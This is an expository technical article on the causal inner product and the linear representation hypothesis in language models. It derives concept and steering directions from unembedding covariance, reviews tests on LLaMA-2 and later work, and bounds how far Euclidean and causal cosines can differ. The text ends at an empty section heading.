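Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden factor that depends on the context and influences the next word. They consider only binary concepts, such as male/female, and order the two values so that the sign of a direction is meaningful. Each concept comes with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The theory assumes that the concept's value can be read from the word alone, so "king" always counts as male.

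Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. English/French and male/female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, because the fourth combination would be a word that is both French and Russian. How often each combination occurs doesn't matter, so language and gender would still be separable if most French text were about men.

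### Each concept has two directions

A concept W has a direction γ_W in the unembedding space if the difference between the two unembedding vectors in every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of γ_W. For example, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" must point in the same direction, though their lengths may differ.

This direction works as a probe. In the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities, a multiple of γ_W can stand in for the difference between their unembedding vectors:

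log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)'(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = αλ(x)'γ_W,

where the positive number α depends on the word pair. One vector therefore gives the odds of female over male for every pair, up to that factor. A probe trained on text can differ from γ_W, because training can also pick up correlations. If French text were mostly about men, a gender probe might partly detect French. The direction from word pairs has no access to such correlations.

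The second direction, λ_W, lies among the context vectors. Take two contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which give different odds of male and female but agree on every concept separable from gender. The difference between their context vectors should be a positive multiple of λ_W. Park and colleagues prove that

λ_W'γ_W > 0 and λ_W'γ_Z = 0 for every Z separable from W.

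Adding cλ_W to a context vector therefore raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to c and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. This makes λ_W a steering vector, a vector added to a model's internal state to change its output.

A concept's unembedding direction and context direction can be quite different. Suppose a model has two coordinates and four tokens, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The gender direction is (2, 0), the language direction is (1, 1), and their Euclidean cosine is 0.71. Adding (2, 0) to a context vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it also raises those of "roi" over "king" by 2, so steering with the unembedding direction changes the language too. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The context direction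 for gender is therefore (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the unembedding direction.

### The definition, and how it joins the two directions

An inner product with matrix M is a causal inner product if γ_W'Mγ_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. It also turns each concept's unembedding direction into its context direction:

Mγ_W = λ_W, up to a positive factor.

The dot product of Mγ_W with γ_W is γ_W'Mγ_W, which is positive because M is positive definite. The dot product of Mγ_W with γ_Z, for any concept Z separable from W, is γ_W'Mγ_Z, which is zero by definition. λ_W has these same two properties. If γ_W and the directions of d − 1 concepts separable from W span the space, only one direction has both properties, so Mγ_W must be λ_W.

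Contexts that differ in only one concept are hard to find in practice, but word pairs are easy to collect, and with M they are enough to build a steering vector. In the toy model, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5) is a causal inner product. It maps the gender direction (2, 0) to (2, −2), the steering direction found above. It maps the language direction (1, 1) to (0, 4), which is orthogonal to (2, 0).

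One can also build M into the coordinates by replacing γ(y) with M^(1/2)γ(y) and λ(x) with M^(−1/2)λ(x), which leaves all probabilities unchanged. A concept then has the same direction among context vectors as among unembedding vectors (a matched representation), and the ordinary cosine equals the causal cosine.

The theorem's condition is demanding. For LLaMA-2-7B, with d = 4,096, each concept would need 4,095 other suitable concepts. Also, at most 4,096 nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions, so if language has more independent factors than that, their directions can be only approximately orthogonal.

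### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues consider it infeasible to find M by estimating thousands of concept directions and solving for a matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal, because this takes too many concepts and each estimate is noisy. They instead assume that when concepts W and Z are separable, the scores λ_W'γ and λ_Z'γ are independent, where γ is the vector of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that the token is French should tell you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only that the scores are uncorrelated.

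Tokens are sampled uniformly from the vocabulary, so "the" is as likely to be drawn as the rarest word fragment. They are not sampled from running text, where separable concepts may well be correlated.

Take d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space, scale each direction to length one under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality under M gives

G'MG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GG'.

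The context directions are the columns of MG, so the covariance matrix of the d scores over the vocabulary is G'MΣMG. The scores are uncorrelated, so this matrix is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Since G'M = G⁻¹, it follows that

G⁻¹Σ(G⁻¹)' = D⁻¹, and so G'Σ⁻¹G = D.

The entry of G'Σ⁻¹G for two different concepts W and Z is γ_W'Σ⁻¹γ_Z, which is zero because D is diagonal. Σ⁻¹ therefore makes all d concepts orthogonal, so it is itself a causal inner product for them.

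The toy model satisfies the assumption because its four tokens cover the four combinations evenly. Their mean is (1.5, 0.5), and Σ has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5), the same matrix as before. Removing "reine" from the vocabulary makes Σ diagonal, with entries 2/3 and 2/9, and raises the causal cosine between gender and language from 0 to 0.5. The concepts are still separable in French and English, but the only French token left is male. The estimate therefore depends on how well the vocabulary covers the combinations of concepts, and real vocabularies have many such gaps. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own.

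### A choice without a principle

The derivation does not determine D. At d = 4,096, M has 8,390,656 free entries, and making 4,096 directions mutually orthogonal imposes 8,386,560 conditions on them. That leaves 4,096 free numbers, one for each diagonal entry of D. Park and colleagues set D = I, which gives M = Σ⁻¹, and say they have no principle for choosing a particular D.

The free parameters in D set the relative lengths of the concept directions. When D = I, the scores for each of the d concepts have a variance of 1 across the vocabulary, so each concept is measured in units of its own standard deviation. This is a natural convention, but other lengths would also keep the same directions at right angles.

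Angles other than 90 degrees depend on D. Suppose W and Z are orthogonal and equally long, and a third concept's direction is their sum. Its cosine with W is 0.71. An inner product that makes W three times as long and leaves Z unchanged raises this cosine to 3/√10 ≈ 0.95. A causal cosine of zero therefore has a meaning in the theory, but a value such as 0.5 partly reflects the choice D = I.

### The causal cosine is a correlation

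With M = Σ⁻¹, the causal cosine has a simple statistical reading. Give each token y a score for concept W,

s_W(y) = λ_W'γ(y) = γ_W'Σ⁻¹γ(y).

Over a random token, the covariance of two such scores is

Cov(s_W, s_Z) = γ_W'Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹γ_Z = γ_W'Σ⁻¹γ_Z,

which is the causal inner product of the two directions. The variance of s_W is γ_W'Σ⁻¹γ_W, the squared length of γ_W. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, and dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives the causal cosine. They are the same number for any two directions, whether or not the assumption about separable concepts holds.

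In the toy model with all four tokens, king, queen, roi and reine have gender scores of 0, 4, 0 and 4 and language scores of 0, 0, 4 and 4, so the correlation between gender and language scores is 0. Without reine, king, queen and roi have gender scores of 0, 6 and 3 and language scores of 0, 3 and 6, and the correlation is 0.5.

As a sanity check, Park and colleagues plot the scores of all 32,000 LLaMA-2 tokens for two pairs of concepts. The scores for male/female and English/French are uncorrelated, while those for two verb endings are correlated. By the identity above, this plot shows the same numbers as the cosines, so it is not an independent check on them.

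The causal cosine also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates that affects raw Euclidean cosines. If an invertible matrix A multiplies every unembedding vector and the same vector β is added to each, Σ becomes AΣA' and γ_W becomes Aγ_W. The inner product is then γ_W'A'(AΣA')⁻¹Aγ_Z, in which A cancels. β has no effect because adding it changes neither the covariance nor the differences between vectors. For example, folding Llama's final normalisation scale into the unembedding vectors leaves every causal cosine unchanged. Comparing tokens by their logits across many texts has the same advantage, so the reason to choose Σ⁻¹ in particular is the assumption about separable concepts.

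### The computation, step by step

1. Take the unembedding vectors of all V tokens, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of a V × d matrix C.
2. Compute Σ = C'C/V.
3. For each concept W, collect word pairs in which both words are single tokens. Average the differences between their unembedding vectors, always in the same order. The average is the estimate of γ_W.
4. Solve Σλ_W = γ_W. The solution λ_W is the estimated context direction, which also serves for steering.
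5. For two concepts W and Z, compute γ_W'λ_Z and divide it by √(γ_W'λ_W) and √(γ_Z'λ_Z). The result is the causal cosine.

Multiplying every γ_W by Σ^(−1/2) (whitening) and then taking ordinary cosines gives the same answer. None of the steps requires text or running the model.

Σ must be invertible, and if the vectors hardly vary in some direction, Σ⁻¹ magnifies any noise in that direction. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) applies the method to 17 models and guards against this by adding a small constant, called a ridge term, to each diagonal entry of Σ. It also doesn't subtract the mean, though it reports that doing so hardly changes the findings. Adding a ridge term makes the result depend on A again, and not subtracting the mean makes it depend on β.

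### The tests on LLaMA-2-7B

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023, with 27 concepts.

| Kind of concept | Number | Example pair | Word pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb forms | 10 | accept, accepts | 6–47 |
| Other word forms | 7 | album, albums | 4–63 |
| Meaning | 5 | actor, actress | 11–21 |
| Word frequency | 1 | bad, terrible | 32 |
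| Language | 4 | April, avril | 22–46 |

Most of the word pairs come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set. ChatGPT-4 produced the pairs for eight of the concepts, including all four language pairs. The data are still noisy after selection because a token can be used in more than one language. The French words "bas" and "est", for example, are single tokens, but the same tokens also begin English words such as "basalt" and "estuary", so their vectors represent more than the French meaning.

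To check whether a concept's pairs share a direction, the test leaves one pair out, estimates the direction from the others, and projects the missing pair onto it with the causal inner product. Leaving the pair out matters because any pair that is included in an average will tend to align with it. For example, four mutually orthogonal differences of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with their mean. For comparison, the test also projects 100,000 random word pairs onto the direction. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the direction much more than random pairs did. The exception was thing/part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This is unsurprising, since the relation between a bus and its seats has little in common with most other cases of having parts.

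The causal cosines between the 27 directions were mostly near zero. The larger ones formed blocks, with the ten verb concepts in one and the four language pairs in another. Simple geometry explains much of this. Suppose English, French, German and Spanish were represented by orthogonal vectors of equal length. French minus English and German minus French would then have a cosine of −0.5, because they share French, while French minus English and Spanish minus German would have a cosine of 0. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that English/French overlapped with French/German and French/Spanish and was nearly orthogonal to German/Spanish. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French/Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals while German capitalises all nouns.

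The Euclidean cosine also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which surprised the authors. Critics also object to the near-zero values because whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) repeats this objection.

For the probing test, Park and colleagues took 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia and computed the dot product of each context vector with the French/Spanish direction. As predicted, the product tended to be negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male/female direction did not separate the two languages. The paper shows these results in histograms and gives no accuracy figure. They support the idea that concepts have directions, but they have no bearing on the choice of inner product, because the dot product between an unembedding direction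 and a context vector uses M only to set the direction's overall length.

Steering does use M, because the steering vector is λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W. ChatGPT-4 wrote contexts that call for the word "king", and the test used 15, such as "Long live the", for which "king" was the model's most probable next token. Adding αλ_W for male/female, with α rising from 0 to 0.4, increased the log odds of "queen" over "king" and barely changed those of "King" over "king". The lower/upper vector increased the log odds of "King" over "king" and barely changed those of "queen" over "king". The French/Spanish vector changed neither much.

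For "Long live the", the most probable next token changed from "king" to "Queen" at α = 0.1 and was "queen" from α = 0.2 onwards, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The results were less clear-cut in other contexts. For "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top token was "em", the start of "emperor", at α = 0.2, then became "queen" as α increased. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token was "woman", with "queen" second.

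The shifts in log odds are weaker evidence than they appear, because they repeat the orthogonality measurement on single word pairs. Adding αλ_W changes the log odds of "King" over "king" by αλ_W'(γ(King) − γ(king)), which is α times the causal inner product of the male/female direction with one pair from the lower/upper concept. The context doesn't appear in this expression, so the shift must be the same in all 15 contexts. Only the ranking over the whole vocabulary depends on the context.

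The theorem also requires context directions to differ from unembedding directions in a specific way, which can be checked separately. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the part of a vector along high-variance directions and enlarges the part along low-variance ones. Acharya and colleagues found roughly this pattern with the same 27 concepts. Differences between unembedding vectors lay mainly in high-variance directions in the four models they checked, and differences between final-layer activations leaned towards low-variance directions in all 17. The match is loose, however, because random directions of the same length also lean towards low-variance directions, and the concepts leaned further than the random directions in only 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions included both Llama 3.2 models. The activations also came from the models reading the words themselves rather than contexts that call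 for those words.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the estimator to the newer models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-4B, using all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages. In leave-one-out tests, most pairs had a clear direction, although the signal was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly near-orthogonal, and the remaining overlaps tended to follow linguistic similarity. Steering shifted the log odds for many concepts but gave only limited control over the text the models went on to write, so the single-token success with "Long live the" does not easily extend to whole passages.

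### Single words, two values, one layer

The theory requires a concept to have two values and pairs of single tokens that differ only in that concept. Truthfulness does not meet this requirement, because no single token in "The earth is flat" makes the sentence untrue. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) adds that a single word pair is ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs partly helps, since "actor" and "actress" differ in gender but not in the other two ways, but male/female had only 11 pairs.

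The theory also applies only to the last layer. Every proof starts from the softmax formula, which takes the inner product of the context vector directly with each unembedding vector. A hidden state from the middle of the network passes through many more layers before that step, and the proofs don't connect its geometry to Σ. Lee and colleagues warn that papers citing the theorems to justify work on middle layers go beyond what anyone has proved.

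### Categories and hierarchies

Most categories have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word is the non-animal version of "dog". Park, Choe and colleagues replace the pairs with sets of words in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). The attribute "animal" corresponds to the set of all tokens that name animals, and "mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because the tokens that name mammals are a subset of those. They keep the same estimate of the causal inner product and work with whitened vectors, whose ordinary dot products equal the causal inner products of the original vectors.

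They also set a stricter condition for steering vectors. Adding the animal vector should make animals more probable without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird, or of a dog against a cat. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, because if "dog" had a higher one than "cat", adding the vector would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". With a suitable origin, all other words have a dot product of zero with the animal vector. The value shared by the animal words gives the attribute a length as well as a direction, which makes it possible to add and subtract attributes.

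Under the causal inner product, hierarchical relations appear as right angles between vectors. The mammal vector minus the animal vector separates mammals from other animals. The animal vector must not affect that separation, so it is orthogonal to the difference. For example, animal could be (3, 0, 0), mammal (3, 2, 0) and bird (3, 0, 2). Mammal minus animal is then (0, 2, 0), and bird minus mammal is (0, -2, 2), both orthogonal to animal. The cosine between mammal and bird is still 9/13, or 0.69, because both contain the animal vector. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, is a polytope, a shape with one corner for each value.

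The test used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each category had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B. The researchers estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words. The held-out words had projections near the predicted value of 1, while random words had projections near 0. Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words removed the effect. Steering from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average. It changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs. Results for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B were similar. The researchers note that the method still works only for the final layer.

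*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes a concept by its attributes instead of its members. For example, a bird might be anything that flies, has feathers and lays eggs. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and the concept is the region where the score along every attribute's direction exceeds its threshold. Combining the conditions of two concepts gives their intersection, which had no counterpart in the earlier theory.

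### From word pairs to prompts

Nguyen and Leng replace the word pairs with contrasting prompts, such as a question with a true and a false answer. They run the model on these prompts and take the difference between the activations at any chosen layer, not only the last. They then divide each difference by its length and add up the results. The length is either Euclidean or the one that the causal inner product implies for context vectors, √(λ'Σλ). This formula uses Σ instead of Σ⁻¹ because context vectors transform in the opposite way to unembedding vectors.

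In LLaMA-2 chat models, the two versions gave nearly the same directions. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the unembedding vectors, which are spread fairly evenly across directions in these models, so weighting by Σ changes little. They also repeated the king and queen test on LLaMA-2-7B. Their directions for gender, capitalisation and language moved the log odds as intended, while directions from principal component analysis, which looks for the axis of greatest variance, moved the log odds for gender and capitalisation the wrong way. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers, their method scored 59.7% with the 7-billion-parameter chat model, compared with 58.2% for principal components. They did not compare their method with steering vectors from word pairs.

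The added flexibility weakens the theory. Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a unit vector in an assumed ideal space, and they drop both the word pairs and causal separability. Their method can find a direction for truthfulness in a middle layer, but it has no rule for which other directions should be orthogonal to it. That rule was the original reason for choosing Σ⁻¹.

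## Under what conditions do cosine similarity and the causal inner product agree?

Cosine similarity and the causal cosine agree on every pair of directions only if the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions. A weaker condition is enough for separable concepts to be at right angles under both measures. If neither condition holds, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest limits how much the two measures can differ.

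Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and the causal cosine uses Σ⁻¹, the usual estimate of the matrix that defines the causal inner product. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that Σ scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the unembedding vectors along that direction. If the vectors form an elliptical cloud, the eigenvectors point along the axes of the ellipse.

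### Agreement on every pair

If Σ = cI, the variance is c in every direction, and u'Σ⁻¹v = u'v/c for any u and v. Each vector's causal length is its ordinary length divided by √c, so c cancels when the inner product is divided by the two lengths, and the causal cosine equals the ordinary one.

The converse also holds. Let e and f be perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, with variances a and b. Their sum and difference are at right angles, because (e + f)'(e − f) = 1 − 1 = 0. Under Σ⁻¹, the inner product of e + f and e − f is 1/a − 1/b, and each has squared length 1/a + 1/b, so

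causal cosine = (1/a − 1/b)/(1/a + 1/b) = (b − a)/(b + a).

This is zero only if a = b. The same argument applies to any two perpendicular eigenvectors, so if the measures agree on every right angle, all the variances are equal and Σ is a multiple of the identity.

For example, let Σ = diag(4, 1), so the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a Euclidean cosine of 0. Their causal inner product is 1/4 − 1 = −0.75, and each has a squared causal length of 1/4 + 1 = 1.25. Their causal cosine is therefore −0.75/1.25 = −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees.

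### Agreement on separable concepts

The Euclidean inner product can be a causal inner product even when the variances differ. In the theorem that Park and colleagues use to derive their estimate, G is a matrix whose columns are the directions of d mutually separable concepts, and any causal inner product M satisfies

G'MG = I and G'Σ⁻¹G = D,

where D is diagonal. Setting M = I turns the first equation into G'G = I, so the concept directions are at right angles in the ordinary sense. The second equation then becomes

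Σ = GD⁻¹G'.

This is the eigendecomposition of Σ. The concept directions are its eigenvectors, and the entries of D⁻¹ are the variances along them, which need not be equal.

Suppose Σ = diag(4, 1), gender has direction (1, 0) and language has direction (0, 1). The cosine between gender and language is 0 under both measures. A third concept, with direction (1, 1), has a Euclidean cosine of 0.71 with each of them, but its causal cosine is 0.45 with gender and 0.89 with language. The causal cosine is higher with language because one unit is a full standard deviation along the language axis and only half of one along the gender axis. The two measures can therefore disagree about related concepts even when every pair of separable concepts in the basis has a cosine of 0 under both.

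Every Σ has d perpendicular eigenvectors, so the two measures always agree on some set of directions. The condition requires the model's concepts to lie along these directions. If all the variances are different, the eigenvectors are unique apart from sign, and each of the d concepts must match one of them. If some variances are equal, the concepts in the subspace with equal variances can point in any direction, as long as they are perpendicular to each other.

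Σ⁻¹ is guaranteed to act as a causal inner product only for concepts from the same basis, meaning a full set of d mutually separable concepts. Suppose that Σ = diag(1, 2, 4) and that two concepts outside that basis have the directions (1, 1, 1) and (−2, 3, −1). These directions are at right angles, and the concepts' scores over the vocabulary are uncorrelated, as the theory requires of separable concepts when M = I. Their causal cosine is nevertheless −0.19 rather than 0.

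### Agreement through matched representations

If every concept has a matched representation, meaning that λ_W and γ_W point the same way, the Euclidean inner product is causal. In the theory, λ_W'γ_Z = 0 for any concept Z that is separable from W. Replacing λ_W with γ_W gives γ_W'γ_Z = 0, which is the definition of a causal inner product with M = I. If d mutually separable concepts also have directions that span the space and scores that are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, their directions must again be eigenvectors of Σ.

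The reverse holds under the same basis assumption. A causal inner product M maps each γ_W to λ_W, up to a positive factor, so if M = I, γ_W and λ_W point in the same direction.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, reach a similar result with a simplified model of text. Concepts are hidden variables with two values each, and a graph links the ones that depend on each other directly. Every combination of values has its own token. If no chain of links connects gender and language, a context that reveals that the next word is French doesn't change the odds of female over male. The resulting change in the context vector must be perpendicular to the gender difference between tokens. If language is matched, this change has the same direction as the language difference between tokens, so the two token differences are also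 perpendicular.

Unrelated concepts in this model are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement than separability. Jiang and colleagues add that the result can fail in real models, because combinations of concepts may not have their own tokens and the directions may not match exactly.

If Σ⁻¹ defines the causal inner product, the unembedding direction γ_W has the context direction Σ⁻¹γ_W. The two point the same way only if γ_W is an eigenvector of Σ. For example, with Σ = diag(4, 1), the unembedding direction (1, 1) has the context direction (0.25, 1), which is 31 degrees away.

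All three conditions depend on the matrix A, which next-token training does not determine. Some choice of A always makes Σ the identity, and another can make it arbitrarily uneven. Whether the conditions hold therefore depends on whether the vectors that training happened to produce are already close to their whitened form.

### How far apart can the two cosines be?

Let κ be the condition number of Σ, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. If two directions have a Euclidean cosine of 0, then by Wielandt's inequality the absolute value of their causal cosine is at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

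To prove it, take two perpendicular vectors u and v of length one, and write p = u'Σ⁻¹u, q = v'Σ⁻¹v and r = u'Σ⁻¹v. The causal cosine is r/√(pq). The matrix with rows (p, r) and (r, q) describes Σ⁻¹ within the plane of u and v. If its eigenvalues are s and t, with s the larger, then p + q = s + t and pq − r² = st. Since pq is at most ((p + q)/2)²,

r²/(pq) = 1 − st/(pq) ≤ 1 − 4st/(s + t)² = ((s − t)/(s + t))².

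Both s and t lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹, so s/t is at most κ, which gives the bound.

Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, give a version for any starting angle. (Their condition number belongs to the whitening map, so its square is the κ used here.) If the Euclidean cosine is c and χ stands for (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), then

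(c − χ)/(1 − χc) ≤ causal cosine ≤ (c + χ)/(1 + χc).

They also show that the two cosines never differ by more than 2(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). The resulting limits are:

| κ | Causal cosine if the Euclidean cosine is 0 | Causal cosine if the Euclidean cosine is 0.5 | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.60 to 0.60 | −0.14 to 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 | −0.82 to 0.82 | −0.54 to 0.94 | 1.04 |
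| 100 | −0.98 to 0.98 | −0.94 to 0.99 | 1.64 |

A Euclidean cosine greater than χ guarantees a positive causal cosine. This threshold is 0.2 at κ = 1.5 and about 0.82 at κ = 10, so at κ = 10 a Euclidean cosine of 0.5 does not determine the sign of the causal cosine.

The bounds also hold with the two inner products swapped, because Σ and Σ⁻¹ have the same condition number. If two concepts are at right angles under the causal inner product, their Euclidean cosine is at most χ. In the earlier toy model with king, queen, roi and reine, κ is about 6.9 and the bound is 0.75. Gender and language had a causal cosine of 0 and a Euclidean cosine of 0.71, close to the bound.

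### Why the worst case is rare

Lin and Sinnamon also prove when the bound is reached. After u and v are scaled to length one, their sum and difference must lie along directions of largest and smallest variance, in either order. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) meet this requirement when Σ = diag(4, 1), because their sum is (2, 0) and their difference is (0, 2). This can easily happen by chance in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen without regard to Σ will almost never come close to it.

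We can estimate what happens to such a pair. Let u and v be random perpendicular vectors of length one, with coordinates uᵢ and vᵢ along the eigenvectors of Σ, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues. Then

u'Σ⁻¹v = sum over i of uᵢvᵢ/λᵢ = sum over i of uᵢvᵢ(1/λᵢ − m),

where m is the average of the 1/λᵢ. Subtracting m changes nothing because the products uᵢvᵢ add up to zero. Each product has a typical size of 1/d and a random sign, so most of the sum cancels. Its typical size is the standard deviation of the 1/λᵢ divided by √d. The squared causal lengths of u and v are both close to m, so

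typical causal cosine ≈ (standard deviation of 1/λᵢ)/(m√d).

Suppose d = 4,096, half of the variances are 10 and half are 1. The worst-case bound on the causal cosine of perpendicular directions is 0.82, but the typical value is only about 0.013, which is smaller by a factor of √d = 64.

But real concept directions are not random. Acharya and colleagues found that differences between unembedding vectors lie mainly in high-variance directions. If concepts lie in the span of only 100 of the 4,096 eigenvectors, and half of those 100 still have variance 10 and half variance 1, the typical causal cosine rises to about 0.08. It would be smaller if the variances within those 100 directions were similar.

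When two concepts share a component along an axis with unusual variance, the effect on their causal cosine depends on whether that variance is high or low. Suppose two directions each have a tenth of their squared length on the same axis, with the same sign, and are otherwise perpendicular. Their Euclidean cosine is 0.1. If the shared axis has variance 100 and all the others have variance 1, their causal cosine is about 0.001. If the shared axis has variance 0.01, it is about 0.92. κ is 100 in both cases, so κ alone is not enough to tell whether an outlying variance will change the cosine a little or a lot.

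### Checking a real model

Each condition corresponds to a measurement on a trained model:

| Check | Condition it tests | Result if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of Σ | Σ is a multiple of the identity | All nearly equal |
| Angle between γ_W and Σ⁻¹γ_W | Separable concepts lie along eigenvectors | Near zero |
| Both cosines on separable pairs | The Euclidean inner product is causal | Both near zero |
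| Both cosines on related pairs | Σ is a multiple of the identity | The same nonzero values |
| Angle between γ_W and a context direction measured from text | Representations are matched | Near zero |

The first step is to subtract the mean of the unembedding vectors or to use only differences between them. Without this step, Σ + μμ' replaces Σ, where μ is the mean. If Σ = I and μ has length 3, this matrix has an eigenvalue of 10 along μ and 1 in every other direction, so an isotropic set appears to have κ = 10.

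The average cosine between random pairs of tokens is not a substitute for looking at Σ. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that centring the vectors makes them look perfectly isotropic by this measure without changing how uneven their variances are.

All measurements must also use the same version of the weights, because a Llama model can meet a condition when the final normalisation scale is folded into the weights but fail it otherwise.

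#### Reading the spectrum

The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues of Σ. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* computes it by multiplying the centred, folded unembedding matrix by its own transpose and finding the eigenvalues of the result. Many programs instead return singular values, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues, so if the largest singular value is 10 times the smallest, κ is 100. Rows for reserved and padding tokens also count towards Σ unless one removes them, even though the model almost never predicts those tokens.

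*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) points out that even a sample from an isotropic normal distribution has unequal eigenvalues, so a perfectly flat spectrum is not a realistic standard. By random matrix theory, a matrix of independent random numbers with LLaMA-2-7B's 32,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates has a κ of about 4.5. With Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, κ is about 2.1. For the LLaMA-2 size, the causal cosine of two perpendicular directions is typically about 0.006, far below Wielandt's bound of 0.63.

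A single tiny eigenvalue can make κ enormous. The Qwen3 models in the singular-directions paper have some singular values near zero, which pushes the bound almost to 1 and makes it useless. *The Secret is in the Spectra* (2020) avoids this by replacing the smallest singular value with one further up the list, at a position determined by the effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry a substantial share of the spectrum. Computed from variances, the effective rank is exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* gives an effective rank of 1.38 for diag(1.8, 0.2) and 1.96 for diag(1.2, 0.8).

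This treats the smallest directions as noise, which is risky for unembedding vectors. In the ten models studied in the singular-directions paper, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values accounted for a large share of the difference between the two most probable next tokens. Σ⁻¹ also magnifies these directions the most. The standard deviation of the 1/λᵢ divided by their mean is more informative than either condition number, because it uses the whole spectrum and gives the typical error directly.

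#### Testing the concepts

If the spectrum is uneven, the two measures can't agree on every pair, but the separable concepts could still lie along eigenvectors. The angle between γ_W and Σ⁻¹γ_W tests this using only the weights. This angle has to be compared with a baseline, because even for the random matrix of LLaMA-2's size, a typical direction is about 21 degrees from its image under Σ⁻¹. This mismatch hardly affects the cosines between different concepts, because the part of Σ⁻¹γ_W that isn't along γ_W points in an essentially random direction. A model can therefore clearly fail the eigenvector and matching conditions even when both measures put most separable concepts close to 90 degrees apart.

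Comparing the two cosines on pairs of concepts measures their disagreement directly. The 27 concepts of Park and colleagues give 351 pairs, but their directions span at most 27 of the 4,096 dimensions, so agreement among them is weak evidence of agreement in the rest of the space. The separable pairs are also an easy test to pass because, as Marinov and colleagues warn, high dimension alone can make whitened directions nearly orthogonal. Related pairs, such as English/French and French/German, are a better test because their cosines should be well away from zero and the two measures can give different values.

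Testing for matched representations requires text, so Jiang and colleagues sampled 150 sentences per language pair from a collection of translated books, each in both languages, and dropped those with fewer than 20 or more than 150 tokens. They averaged the differences between LLaMA-2-7B's context vectors for the two versions, then computed the absolute cosine between this average and each of the 27 unembedding directions, using the non-matching concepts as a control. The average difference was better aligned with the matching concept's unembedding direction than with the others, but the two were far from identical.

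The theory requires a direction to have the right sign, which taking the absolute value hides. Translated sentences also differ in more than the language of the next word, so a low cosine may partly reflect a poor estimate of the context direction. It would help to compare the measured context direction with both γ_W and Σ⁻¹γ_W, since both comparisons use the same noisy estimate. A context direction closer to Σ⁻¹γ_W would be evidence for the causal inner product over the Euclidean one for that concept.

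## Why might gradient descent produce a geometry in which cosine works?

Infinitely many sets of vectors have the same training loss, but gradient descent from an ordinary random start ends up near only some of them. It tends to give the context vectors and the unembedding vectors the same overall shape, which fixes the angles that the loss doesn't determine. Whether those angles reflect meaning depends on the text. In a simplified model of text, different concepts end up at right angles, as the causal inner product requires. Real text is less regular than this model, and most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that breaks part of the symmetry the argument relies on.

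### Rotations and stretches

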